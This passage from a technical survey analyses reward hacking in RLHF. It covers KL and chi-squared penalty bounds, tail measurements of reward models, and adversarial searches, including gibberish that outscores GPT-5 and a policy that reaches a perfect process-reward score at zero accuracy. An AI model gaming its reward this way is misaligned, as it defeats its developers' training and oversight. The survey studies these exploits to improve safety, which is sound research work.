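If χ² is 0.08, the mean error can rise by at most 0.28 standard deviations. If it is 999, the limit is about 32 standard deviations. The bound is exact when the error takes two values, one on the exploit and one everywhere else. In the earlier toy model, where one response in a thousand was bad and had an error of 3, the variance was 0.009. A policy that always gives the bad response has a mean error about 3 higher than the base policy's, which matches the bound, √(999 × 0.009).

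This argument requires the error to have finite variance, but not a light tail. For the Student t-distribution used earlier, the KL divergence of the policies in the proof of catastrophic Goodhart falls as the threshold t rises, but their χ² divergence grows from about 9 at t = 10 to 907 at t = 1,000, so a limit on χ² excludes them.

A chi-squared penalty also fails when the tails are very heavy. If the tail falls as 1/x^a, the χ² of these policies is roughly t^(a−2). As t grows, this grows if a is above 2, where the variance is finite, and shrinks to zero if a is below 2. A chi-squared penalty thus moves the dividing line from exponential tails to tails with finite variance.

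In *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, Tang, Chen and He (2026) apply the same inequality to the reward model's training data, which may come from several policies and from other prompts. They bound the mean error itself, instead of its change, by √(1 + χ²) times the root-mean-square error on the training data. The multiplier is the product of one factor for the mismatch in prompts and one for the mismatch in responses. A reward model can therefore become unreliable because users ask new kinds of questions, even if the policy has hardly changed.

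### Proxies that correlate with true value

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) characterize a proxy reward by its correlation with true value instead of its error. They call the proxy r-correlated if this correlation is r > 0 under the base policy. By their definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy has a lower true value than the base policy.

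Their main theorem follows from the inequality above. Rescale proxy reward and true value to have mean zero and standard deviation one under the base policy, and call the results u and v. The difference u − r·v then has variance 1 − r². If Δu and Δv are the changes in the means after training, the inequality gives Δu − r·Δv ≤ √((1 − r²) · χ²), and therefore

Δv ≥ ( Δu − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ) / r.

With a correlation of 0.9 and a χ² of 1, a proxy increase of more than 0.44 standard deviations guarantees that true value has improved. With a χ² of 100, the same guarantee requires an increase of more than 4.4 standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues do not claim that such an improvement is always possible. The theorem lets a developer check for improvement after training, but only if the correlation is known, and estimating the correlation requires reliable judgments of true value.

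For agents that act over many steps, χ² is measured between the distributions of states and actions the two policies reach, because small changes in each action can add up to a very different situation. For a chatbot that gives a single response, this is the same as comparing the distributions of responses.

### Coverage and best-of-N sampling

Theorists often write 1 + χ² as a coverage coefficient. It equals the average of π(y)/π₀(y) over outputs from π, and a low value means that the base policy already produces the kinds of output that π favours. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show that coverage limits every method, and not just those with a poor choice of penalty. For any method of choosing responses, they construct a case in which some policy with coverage coefficient C beats the result by at least

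¼ · √( C × mean squared error under the base policy ).

Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from the base policy and returns the one with the highest score. A response can be returned only if it is among the N draws, so the probability of returning it is at most N times its probability under the base policy. The method's coverage coefficient is therefore at most N, and the mean error of the returned response is at most √N times the root-mean-square error under the base policy. For example, if the root-mean-square error is 0.01 and N is 100, the mean error is at most 0.1.

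Raising N makes a good response more likely to be among the candidates, but it also gives the reward model more chances to pick one it overrates. Huang and colleagues prove that this second effect does grow as √N in some cases, up to logarithmic factors. In a test on grade-school mathematics problems with an open reward model, accuracy first rose with N and then fell, while the reward model's score kept rising.

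Best-of-N sampling is safe from exploits with base probabilities like e⁻¹⁰⁰, whatever their scores, because they never appear among the draws.

### One exploit under two penalties

Suppose that a trained policy behaves like the base policy 99% of the time and uses an exploit with base probability q the other 1% of the time. When q is far below 1%, the two divergences are approximately

KL ≈ 0.01 · log(0.01/q) and χ² ≈ 0.01²/q.

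For q = e⁻¹⁰⁰, the KL divergence is about 0.95 nats and χ² is about 10⁻⁴ · e¹⁰⁰, or 2.7 × 10³⁹. The table uses the exact formulas. Its last two columns show how far the exploit's reward must exceed the average reward of other outputs for the reward gained from this change to offset either penalty at a weight of 0.1.

| Base probability of the exploit | KL divergence | χ² | Extra reward needed, KL penalty | Extra reward needed, χ² penalty |
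|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.014 nats | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.9 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.082 nats | 100 | 0.82 | 1,000 |
| e⁻¹⁰⁰ | 0.94 nats | 2.7 × 10³⁹ | 9.4 | 2.7 × 10⁴⁰ |

For fairly common exploits, changing the penalty's weight can have nearly the same effect as choosing a different penalty. The choice of penalty determines the outcome when exploits are extremely rare, because no reward model gives scores near 10⁴⁰.

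Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, reach the same conclusion from the ideal policies. For rewards within a range R, adding a chi-squared penalty cuts the largest factor by which the ideal policy can multiply an output's probability from about e^(R/β) to about 1 + R/β. With R = 10 and β = 0.1, these are e¹⁰⁰ and 101. (They define χ² as half the quantity used here, which changes the weight but not the argument.)

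Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four responses. The base policy gives a mediocre response, worth ½, half the time. It gives an excellent response, worth 1, with probability 1/(2n), and a rare worthless response with the same probability. The rest of the time it gives a common worthless response. If n = 1,000, a dataset of 1,000 comparisons has about a 14% chance of containing neither rare response, and the fitted reward model may then score one as the other. In that case, with β = 0.05, the ideal policy under the KL penalty would give the rare worthless response about 96% of the time. Under the combined penalty, it would do so at most 2% of the time and would mostly give the mediocre response. A larger β would help the KL policy here, but the paper also has a more complex example in which no β works well.

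In actual training, the gap has been much smaller. Laidlaw and colleagues trained language models against a small reward model and treated a larger one's scores as the true value. The base policy scored 16.37 on the larger model, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. With the best weight for each penalty, KL training reached 16.81 and chi-squared training 16.94. These are medians over five runs, and the KL results had a standard deviation of 0.27, so chi-squared's advantage of 0.13 could be chance. Using either penalty made a far larger difference than the choice between them. This may be because the runs never came near the extremely rare outputs on which the two penalties differ most.

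### Whether training meets the bad cases

Fluri and colleagues' constructions let an adversary choose the reward model and place its errors where they do the most harm. The proofs don't show that fitting a neural network to comparisons would put the errors there. Lukas Fluri acknowledges that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and that it remains open how far these failures explain the errors seen in practice. The proofs also assume that training finds the best policy for the learned reward.

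Training may be far from that ideal. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analyse REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, with exact gradients. They construct a case in which the base policy gives an optimal response at least one time in six, but training first drives that probability close to zero while the mean reward rises throughout. The number of steps needed to recover grows exponentially with the accuracy required, even with a KL penalty. If training can lose a common and correct response, it can presumably miss a rare exploit too. This fits the earlier result of Shang and colleagues that wrong rewards on sufficiently improbable outputs barely affect training.

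But training does find errors that are only moderately rare. Dandapanthula and colleagues trained a model to write clinical notes from transcripts of doctor–patient conversations. The proxy reward came from a second language model, which judged how complete each note was and gave credit for vital signs even if the first model had invented them. Before training, the researchers had the judge's instructions revised using eight labelled notes from the base policy. After 128 training updates, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs had still risen from 1.6% to 19.8%, and quality, as rated by a stronger model, had fallen from 0.651 to 0.563.

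They found a similar result by calculation rather than training, for a model answering trivia questions after a user has expressed a wrong belief. The base policy gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time, compared with 37.7% for the ideal policy under a judge that rewarded agreement with the user.

These experiments answer the objection for errors with base probabilities of a few percent, but they don't test probabilities like e⁻¹⁰⁰. They also show a limit of the chi-squared penalty. Measured only by whether a note had three or more invented vital signs, the change in the clinical experiment had a χ² of about 2, so a developer who allowed a χ² of 100 to leave room for improvement would not have prevented it.

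More labels in the right places would help more. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that the regret under the penalized objective is at most

C · Var(remaining error) / (2β),

where the variance is under the distribution of the labelled outputs. C is the largest factor by which the relevant optimized policies exceed that distribution on any output. They therefore recommend labelling outputs that optimized policies could plausibly reach, for a range of true rewards close to the current judge. Eight clinical notes chosen in this way kept the share with invented vital signs at 1.0% and quality at 0.658. In the trivia task, sampling from the base policy took more than 14,000 draws to label every answer at least once, against 450 with the recommended distribution.

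This also suggests a way around the result that no data distribution is safe against every kind of bad response, because the labels need to cover only the kinds that a plausible optimized policy would produce. The weak point is the assumption that the true reward is close to the judge. Dandapanthula and colleagues concede that this assumption usually can't be verified.

### Whether the limits forbid useful novelty

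A limit on probability ratios applies to good outputs as well as exploits. If χ² is capped at 100, a policy can produce an output with a base probability of one in a million at most about 1% of the time. For a base probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, the maximum is about 2 × 10⁻²¹. If a correct proof and a string of gibberish are both this unlikely under the base policy, the limit effectively rules out both. Such a limit is therefore most useful when the base policy is already capable.

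Chi-squared divergence also grows exponentially with the length of a response. A mild change of style might shift every token's distribution by 0.01 nats of KL divergence, which for small shifts corresponds to a χ² of about 0.02. Over 500 tokens, the KL divergence adds up to 5 nats, while χ² compounds to about 1.02⁵⁰⁰ − 1, or 20,000. A χ² limit of 100 would rule out the new style even if it were harmless. The bound on the error would also be useless, because it would allow the average error to change by 141 standard deviations.

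How tightly the policy is restricted should depend on how accurate the reward is. The bound contains the product of χ² and the variance of the error, so if the error's standard deviation is a tenth as large, χ² can be a hundred times larger for the same bound. If a reliable program checks the proofs, there is little error to exploit and little reason to limit novelty. If the reward comes from a network fitted to ordinary responses, the lower bound from the best-of-N paper applies, and no method that relies only on an average squared error can be guaranteed to distinguish an excellent rare output from a worthless one. Likewise, in the four-response example, a policy that avoids both rare responses loses the excellent one, but there is no evidence about which one that is.

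The other reply is to train in stages. Huang and colleagues (2026) show that training can reach distant optima if the developers repeatedly replace the base policy in the KL penalty with the latest trained policy. Each stage stays close to its starting point, but the total distance has no fixed limit. However, they assume the reward is correct, and the method raises the probability of exploits just as much as that of discoveries. If each stage can double an output's probability, 138 stages are enough to bring an exploit from e⁻¹⁰⁰ to 1%. The chi-squared bound protects such a sequence only if the developers collect new labels for the current policy's outputs at each stage and use them to measure and correct the reward model's error.

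### The distribution that decides each result

| Result | Decisive distribution | What matters about it |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic Goodhart (Kwa and colleagues) | Base policy | How slowly the tail of the proxy reward falls |
| Low error guarantees low regret (Fluri and colleagues) | Data used to measure the error | Probability of the rarest output |
| Low error permits high regret (Fluri and colleagues) | The same data | Probability of some group of bad outputs |
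| Correlated proxies (Laidlaw and colleagues) | Base policy | Correlation of proxy and true value, and χ² from the base policy |
| Reward shift (Tang and colleagues) | Reward model's training data | Mean squared error, and χ² from those data |
| Choice of labels (Dandapanthula and colleagues) | Outputs chosen for labelling | Remaining error, and coverage of the optimized policies |

The last three results depend on the trained policy because they compare its probabilities with those of the decisive distribution. A distribution that makes all strings equally likely gives the rarest output the highest possible probability. That probability is still 10⁻⁴⁵⁰ for strings of 100 tokens, so the guarantee based on the rarest output is useless even in its most favourable case.

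The variances and correlations in these theorems are those of the whole distribution, including outputs that a sample would miss. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 1 on nearly all outputs but equals 10,000 on one in a million. The true variance is about 101, but the variance estimated from a sample of 10,000 outputs would almost always be about 1. A developer who used that estimate in the chi-squared bound would underestimate the possible damage by a factor of about ten.

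## Measurements on sampled and enumerated outputs

A developer can look for large errors by scoring either a sample of outputs or every possible output of a given kind. Sampling works for text of any length but tends to miss rare outputs. Enumeration includes them all but is practical only for very short outputs.

### Random tokens and model-written text

Kwa and colleagues sampled from two distributions. The first made all strings equally likely and gave 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. The second, closer to a base policy, gave 16,000 texts of at most 133 tokens from Llama 7B-chat, an open chat model from Meta. The model ran at temperature 1, so it drew each token with the probability it had assigned. Each text began with five random tokens, so the texts were not ordinary answers to users' questions.

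The scores came from two reward models, a small one from the OpenAssistant project based on Pythia 1.4B and a medium one, Starling 7B-alpha. The paper's description of its method lists Pythia and Llama 7B-chat as the scorers of the random strings, but its results and captions list Pythia and Starling. The results and captions are almost certainly right, because Llama 7B-chat is not a reward model and Starling's developers built Starling from it. Only Starling scored the Llama texts.

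| Inputs | Reward model | Shape of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | Pythia 1.4B | Close to normal |
| Random tokens | Starling 7B-alpha | Slight right skew, heavier-tailed than normal |
| Llama 7B-chat texts | Starling 7B-alpha | Left skew, otherwise close to normal |

These readings come partly from probability plots, which compare the sorted scores with the values expected from a reference distribution. With an exponential reference, the plot bends downward if the tail is light and gets steadily steeper if it is heavy. The plot for the Llama texts bent downward. The plot for Starling on random tokens was consistent with either a light or a heavy tail, though a single outlier suggested a heavy one.

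Kwa and colleagues also used the Hill estimator, which divides each of the largest scores in a sample by the cut-off score just below them and averages the logarithms of the ratios. As the cut-off rises, the estimate settles near 1/a if the tail follows a power law 1/x^a, and drifts toward zero if the tail is light. For the Llama texts, the estimate never settled. For Starling on random tokens, it seemed to stay near 0.20 over part of the range of cut-offs and fluctuated over the rest. A true value of 0.20 would mean a heavy tail like 1/x⁵, but Kwa and colleagues judged the plot consistent with a light tail.

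That judgment is defensible, because normal data can also produce 0.20. For a standard normal distribution, the estimator gives about 0.21 with the cut-off at the top 5% and 0.13 at the top 1%. The estimate also depends on the zero point, which is arbitrary for a reward model. Adding 2 to every score halves the 0.21. Hsu and colleagues avoid an arbitrary zero by measuring each score's distance from a fixed maximum, but they still have to choose a cut-off. An extreme cut-off leaves few scores, which makes the estimate noisy, while a less extreme one includes ordinary scores in the tail.

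An earlier report of light tails was based on less evidence. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* reports that the highest scores from two reward models, with about 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, were below 100. But 30,000 draws from the heavy-tailed Student t-distribution used earlier would also stay below 100 about 97% of the time.

The random strings are all about equally worthless, so their scores differ almost entirely because of error, but no sensible policy writes such text. The Llama texts come from a plausible policy, but their scores mix error with true value. Kwa and colleagues infer light-tailed error from light-tailed scores, since the inference fails only if heavy tails in error and true value cancel, which they consider unusual. They give the Llama texts more weight and conclude that Starling is probably light-tailed in the sense that matters for their theorem.

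### Why random strings miss exploits

Uniform sampling almost never produces degenerate strings such as repeated tokens or near-empty text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a random string of 1,024 tokens has about a one-in-a-million chance of containing the same token three times in a row. The chance that at least one of 30,000 strings does is about 3%. Near-empty text could not appear because every string had the same length.

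Averaging also hides extremes. Suppose a highly simplified reward model adds 1 to the score for half of all tokens and subtracts 1 for the other half. The scores of random 1,024-token strings would be almost perfectly normal, with a standard deviation of 32, and the best of 30,000 would score about 130. A string made only of tokens that add 1 would score 1,024. The normal curve would describe random strings accurately but give no evidence that such a high-scoring string exists. Adversarial strings are those whose parts all push the score in the same direction, which independent random tokens hardly ever do.

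Low scores on random strings, like those in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, can therefore be falsely reassuring.

### Every one-token answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, used ten open reward models to score every possible single-token response to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Nine of the models had 3 to 27 billion parameters and were in the top twenty of RewardBench, a public ranking. The tenth was the highest-ranked model with 2 billion parameters. The models built on Google's Gemma 2 have a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, and those built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000. Both vocabularies include word fragments, emoji, pieces of code and control tokens.

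On all ten models, most tokens scored low and a few scored much higher. Skewness, which is 0 for a symmetric distribution and 2 for an exponential one, ranged from 0.07 to 1.76. Raw scores are not comparable between models because one model's scores averaged about −30 and another's about 17.

The table gives the extremes of two models in standard deviations (SD), based on the mean and variance over the tokens the models share. The last two rows show how far above the mean the largest of that many draws would typically be.

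| | 2B model (Gemma 2) | 3B model (Llama 3.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | −5.3 | −6.8 |
| Highest score | +4.6, for "LOVE" (7.0 SD above the mean) | +3.4, for "freedom" (6.3 SD above) |
| Lowest score | −9.6 (3.1 SD below) | −11.4 (2.9 SD below) |
| Typical maximum, normal | 4.6 SD | 4.4 SD |
| Typical maximum, exponential | 12 SD | 11 SD |

The upper tails are heavier than those of a normal distribution but much lighter than those of an exponential. The list includes every one-token response to this prompt, so it cannot have missed a rarer one-token exploit.

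Much of the tail consists of good answers rather than errors. On the 2B model, the highest-scoring tokens include "felicity", "wonder", "HOPE" and several spellings of "love". The model makes some small mistakes, such as scoring "miraculous" above "miracle" when only the noun answers the question. The worst errors are among the lowest-scoring tokens, where words for minority groups appear alongside slurs and code fragments. Optimization will not push a policy toward these underrated words, but it may teach the policy to avoid discussing those groups.

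Christian and colleagues found that words more common in English scored higher on eight of the ten models, the opposite of what one would expect if reward models tended to overrate rare inputs. When they controlled for how positive a word is, the effect remained on five models, and on eight when the prompt asked for the worst thing ever. Some words, including "depends" and "impossible", scored well as answers to both the best and the worst thing. These are mild exploits, since a policy could use them without attending to the question.

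Separating error from true value requires human judgments. Christian and colleagues used judgments from EloEverything, a website where over 12,000 users had made 1.8 million comparisons between things, people and concepts. They measured agreement by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged 0.29 between models and people and 0.55 between pairs of models. Users ranked "Universe" first, while the models ranked it around 320th on average, and one model ranked "Sports bra" first. The website's users are not a representative sample and saw pictures with the items, so some of the disagreement is not model error. However, the models' rankings were closer to each other than to the human ranking, which suggests shared errors that averaging several models would not remove.

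### From one token to twenty

To search longer answers, Christian and colleagues started from a string such as a row of x's and repeatedly swapped tokens, guided by the gradient of the score. On the 2B model, the best single token scored +4.6, "LOVE" with two asterisks on each side scored +9.0, and a three-token string containing "LIFE" scored +9.4. The highest score overall was +9.7, from a search that started with about twenty tokens and used a prompt that no longer asked for one word.

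Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the score difference from the asterisks alone implies a 99% chance that a person would prefer the decorated "LOVE" to the plain one. This is surely an error, but the input isn't rare. Double asterisks are the Markdown code for bold type, and in Christian and colleagues' rankings they are the second most likely first token from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model of the same size, just after "Love". Most of the gain from searching came from formatting that a base policy already tends to produce.

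The best score rose only from +9.445 at three tokens to +9.680 at about twenty, although the two prompts are not strictly comparable. The +9.7 string ends "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!", which is clumsy praise rather than random noise. A winning answer to the question about the worst thing scored +7.5 and includes the sentence "This famous response WINS!" A heavy tail would need scores that keep climbing as strings become less probable, and these seem to level off. We can't tell from the +9.7 score how large the error is, because a stronger search might go higher and a sensible answer of the same length might score just as high.

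### Reward models from 2025 and 2026

No published work appears to have repeated Kwa and colleagues' tests on a reward model from 2025 or 2026. Several studies have scored large samples of ordinary answers with recent reward models, mostly to study best-of-N sampling.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. The problems were in mathematics and programming, and the six reward models ranked near the top of RewardBench 2. Correct responses had higher average scores, but incorrect ones often had a larger variance. If both sets of scores are normal, the best incorrect response overtakes the best correct one at roughly

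N = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 · (difference in standard deviations)²) ).

For example, if correct answers score 2 points higher on average than incorrect ones, and the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for incorrect answers, the crossover occurs at about 3,000 responses. Both tails are light, so this failure comes from error that depends on true value rather than from a heavy tail.

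*Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) found something similar when Skywork-Reward-V2, a widely used open reward model, scored a small Llama model's solutions to competition mathematics problems. In nine sets of scores, the bulk of the distribution was lopsided with several peaks, but the top 20% followed a normal curve. However, the top 20% is a broad definition of a tail, since most of it lies within two standard deviations of the mean, where the normal and many heavy-tailed distributions look alike.

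*Sample, Don't Search* (2025) assumes roughly normal scores, so that the maximum of many samples follows the Gumbel distribution, a standard law for extremes. A good fit to that law would not rule out a heavy tail, because maxima from some heavy-tailed distributions also approach it, including the log-normal and those whose tails fall like e^(−x^θ) with θ below 1. Zhang and colleagues had to create their heavy-tailed rewards artificially, in one case by adding noise from a Weibull distribution.

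The most direct evidence about the top of the range comes from answers that a program can check. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared the top-scoring eighth of responses with the average response for 13 reward models on five tasks. In 59 of the 65 model-task combinations, the top eighth was correct at least as often as the average. The six exceptions were all in Python programming. In one of them, which used a 7B Starling model, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs instead of a random one lowered the share of correct answers by 16.5 percentage points. So a reward model from the family whose scores looked nearly normal on Llama's texts can still score incorrect programs above correct ones.

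Gui and colleagues also tested which measurements predict where a limit on N will help. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the correctness of the top-scoring responses reached 0.98 and ordinary ranking accuracy reached 0.97. The spread of the top scores, which ignores correctness, reached only 0.36, no better than chance given its wide margin of error. Plots of scores alone, like those of Kwa and colleagues, therefore give little indication of whether the best-scoring outputs are good.

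### What a clean sample can exclude

If an exploit has probability p under the sampled distribution, the chance that n draws all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5% when p is about 3/n. A sample of n outputs with no exploits therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only exploits more common than about 3 in n.

| Sample | Draws | Rarest exploit excluded | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yano and colleagues, one problem and model | 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 8.1 nats |
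| Kwa and colleagues, Llama texts | 16,000 | 1 in 5,300 | 8.6 nats |
| Kwa and colleagues, random tokens | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 nats |
| Yano and colleagues, all responses | 28.8 million | 1 in 9.6 million | 16 nats |

The last row applies only to exploits that work across problems and language models. Ruling out one with a surprisal of 100 nats would take about 8 × 10⁴³ draws. The 30,000 random strings provide no evidence about exploits that are rare among random strings but common under a language model. Someone must also check the highest-scoring outputs, because an exploit that scores only slightly above good answers will not stand out in a histogram.

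Best-of-N experiments can also miss rare errors. Gui and colleagues prove that if two reward models differ only in the quality of their top-scoring fraction δ of outputs, their best-of-N results differ by at most Nδ times the range of true value. For a fraction of one in a million and N = 1,000, that is 0.1% of the range. These experiments can miss a smooth heavy tail too. In simulations with Student t errors, true value had clearly begun to fall by N = 512 when the distribution had six degrees of freedom or fewer. With 30 degrees of freedom, true value was still rising, although in theory it must eventually return to the average.

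A training run can easily draw more samples than the test its reward model passed. Zhang and colleagues trained on 50,000 prompts with four responses to each, or 200,000 responses in a single pass. A test of 30,000 draws would miss an exploit with a probability of 1 in 100,000 74% of the time, but the exploit would appear at least once in those 200,000 responses 86% of the time, even if training had not made it more likely.

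## Deliberate searches for high-scoring inputs

A search can find a string that would never appear in a sample. Most published searches report only the string's score, so they provide stronger evidence about whether large errors exist than about whether they matter.

### A gradient-guided search on Starling

After their random sampling, Kwa and colleagues searched for a 133-token text that Starling would score highly, using the same kind of gradient-guided token swaps as Christian and colleagues. The best text after 1,000 rounds scored 2.2377 and had a log-probability of about −1,339.7 under Llama 7B-chat, or 10.1 nats of surprisal per token. Picking uniformly at random from Llama's 32,000 tokens would give 10.4 nats per token, so Llama would essentially never generate this text.

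They then calculated how much mean reward a policy would gain by producing this text 1% of the time and otherwise behaving like Llama. The policy's KL divergence from Llama is 0.01 × (log 0.01 + 1,339.7), or 13.35 nats. The paper gives the gain as 0.02571, but the expression printed next to it, 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329), equals 0.019. The printed result matches 0.01 × (2.2377 + 0.3329), so the paper probably omitted a minus sign and the mean reward of Llama's own texts was −0.3329.

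Both gains are tiny, and even the larger one offsets the penalty only if β is below about 0.002. If ordinary scores are roughly normal, using the same 13.35 nats to favor higher-scoring ordinary texts would raise the mean score by about 5.2 standard deviations.

The break-even formula supports the same conclusion. At this surprisal, it requires a score about 52 standard deviations above the mean. This text scored about 2.57 points above the mean, which would be 52 standard deviations only if ordinary scores had a standard deviation below 0.05. A reward model with so little spread would give almost every preference a probability within about four percentage points of 50%.

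The calculation may understate the danger because it treats the exploit as one exact text. If half of the 133 tokens made no difference to the score, a policy could fill those places with tokens the base policy was likely to produce. The surprisal would then fall to about 670 nats and the break-even reward to about 37 standard deviations. The search also maximized only the score, so it would not have favored a text with a slightly lower score and a surprisal of 50 nats, even though such a text would be far more dangerous.

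Kwa and colleagues concede that they searched only part of the space, so a more powerful search might still find a tail heavy enough to cause catastrophic Goodhart.

### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

A different kind of search has since found much larger errors, though in other reward models. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* describes attacks on two versions of Skywork-Reward-V2, built on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. The Llama version ranked first on RewardBench 2. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write text that the reward model scored highly, which required access to the reward model's scores but not its gradients.

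The researchers placed a fixed mapping between the two models. It turned each token into an unrelated one, so a fluent answer reached the reward model as gibberish. In one version, the two models had different vocabularies, and the researchers used one model's vocabulary to interpret the other's token numbers. In the other, the models shared a vocabulary, and the researchers shuffled it at random.

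They tested each trained attack on 100 prompts, with eight responses per prompt, and compared each response with the answer OpenAI's GPT-5 gave to the same prompt. The table gives mean scores, with the share of responses that outscored GPT-5's answer in brackets.

| Responses | Llama version | Qwen version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | +8.12 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 (0%) | −7.94 (1%) |
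| Attack with different vocabularies | +33.64 (97.6%) | +16.86 (97.9%) |
| Attack with a shuffled vocabulary | +43.78 (100%) | +14.81 (92.9%) |

On the Llama version, the shuffled attack outscored GPT-5 by 26.3 points on average. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, taken literally, a person would prefer GPT-5's answer to the gibberish about four times in a trillion. One response to a request for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog consists of repeated programming terms, punctuation and scraps of several languages. It scored +43.75, against +30.63 for GPT-5's story. If the correct score for such text is no higher than the score random tokens receive, the error is about 47 points. Even the lowest-scoring of the eight responses to each prompt averaged +42.78, so a few lucky outputs do not account for the attack's high average.

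Before training, text from the shuffled vocabulary averaged −18.15, well below even random tokens, so the mapping alone didn't produce these scores. Only 9 of 800 responses beat GPT-5's answer, perhaps on prompts where that answer scored badly. Reinforcement learning then raised the average by 62 points.

The researchers also examined how the score depends on length, using the attack with different vocabularies on the Llama version. They cut the responses off at multiples of 256 tokens and scored what remained. The mean score stayed below GPT-5's average up to 1,792 tokens, where it was about +7, then jumped to above +30 at the full 2,048. In the earlier repetition examples, by contrast, reward grew smoothly with the number of copies.

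The researchers suggest that the reward model gives extreme scores only when the text is long enough. But cutting a text short also removes its ending, and training had rewarded only complete texts. The last 256 tokens might therefore have much the same effect on their own. Scoring the endings separately would help settle this. It is also unclear whether texts longer than the 2,048-token limit would score higher still.

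### What the gibberish leaves open

These attacks show that a leading reward model makes very large errors on some inputs, but not that its error is heavy-tailed. That also depends on how probable the strings are under an ordinary base policy, which the researchers did not report. Measuring these probabilities would take only one pass of each string through a language model.

If we use GPT-5's average score as an estimate of the best ordinary response's score, the shuffled attack dominates the ideal policy when its surprisal is below 26.3/β, which is 263 nats for β = 0.1 and 2,630 nats for β = 0.01.

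A 2,048-token string with 10 nats per token, the same rate as the text that Kwa and colleagues found, would have a surprisal of about 20,000 nats and would dominate only for β below about 0.0013. However, the gibberish is repetitive, and language models tend to continue repetitions. If the first 100 tokens were unpredictable, at 10 nats each, and the model gave every later token a probability of 99%, the string's surprisal would be only about 1,020 nats, and it would dominate for β below about 0.026.

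Even so, the tail need not be heavy. Suppose that ordinary responses have normally distributed scores around GPT-5's average, with a standard deviation of 5. A score above 43.78 would then have a probability of about 1 in 14 million, whereas a string with a surprisal of 1,020 nats has a probability of about 1 in 10⁴⁴³. Such a string would be far too rare to make the tail heavier than a normal distribution's, yet the ideal policy under a weak penalty would still produce it. The gibberish would also pass the test in *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, since it scores below 100.

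The attack also differs from ordinary training in that it had no KL penalty and the mapping made the attacking model's outputs gibberish from the start. An ordinary policy starts with fluent text. If it happened to write some gibberish, the score would probably be low, like the −18.15 before training or the −3.42 for random tokens, and training would make similar text less likely. The experiment therefore shows that reinforcement learning can reach extreme scores when it starts from gibberish, but not that a policy would reach them from fluent answers.

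### A failed search is weak evidence of safety

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) searched for errors in process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the finished response. They used gradients to find short token sequences that would raise the scores of flawed solutions to competition mathematics problems. The scores lie between 0 and 1, so no heavy tail is possible.

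Adding 100 tokens raised the average score given by a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model from 0.237 to 0.954. The same tokens raised the scores of flawed solutions to eight new problems from 0.305 to 0.924, so they worked as a general exploit. They were mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore". A 7-billion-parameter model from the same family was much harder to exploit, with scores rising from 0.287 to 0.352 at best.

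On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the search lowered the score from 0.658 to 0.437. Tiwari and colleagues describe this model as resisting optimization entirely. They suggest this is because they scored each solution by its lowest-scoring step, so a gain on one step can be lost on another. But the search ended below its starting score, so it did not find the highest score available.

Ordinary reinforcement learning then exploited the same Qwen model within 100 steps. The policy's score reached 1.0 while its accuracy fell to zero, because it had learned to write only that it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no mathematical mistake for the Qwen model to penalize. Unlike optimized strings of tokens, it is also a natural way for a chat model to begin an answer. The gradient search could not have found this exploit because it only added tokens to solutions that already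 contained mistakes.

### Readable attacks on leading reward models

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning without a token mapping. Their attacking policy started as an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model. They rewarded it for responses that the target reward model scored above average but a second reward model scored very low. The second model stood in for human judgment, which would have been too expensive to collect during training.

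They attacked three of the best reward models of the time and asked four people to compare the resulting responses with ordinary ones, without telling them which method produced each one. The table shows how often people agreed that the response the target model preferred was worse. It also includes a policy they trained on the ordinary reward for three times as many steps as gave the best results.

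| Target reward model | Targeted attack | Ordinary training for too long | Weakness found by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 20% | Repeating the prompt |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 24% | Gibberish in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 18% | Missing punctuation |

Each percentage comes from about 50 comparisons and is uncertain by several points, but the gap between the two kinds of training is far larger. The gap was even wider in a synthetic test where a larger reward model supplied the true value. The researchers also counted only responses whose true value was at least 1.96 standard deviations below average in that test. The targeted attack produced such responses for 93% of training prompts, compared with 3% for ordinary training that ran too long. The overtrained policy often wrote good responses with minor quirks,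 such as too much formatting.

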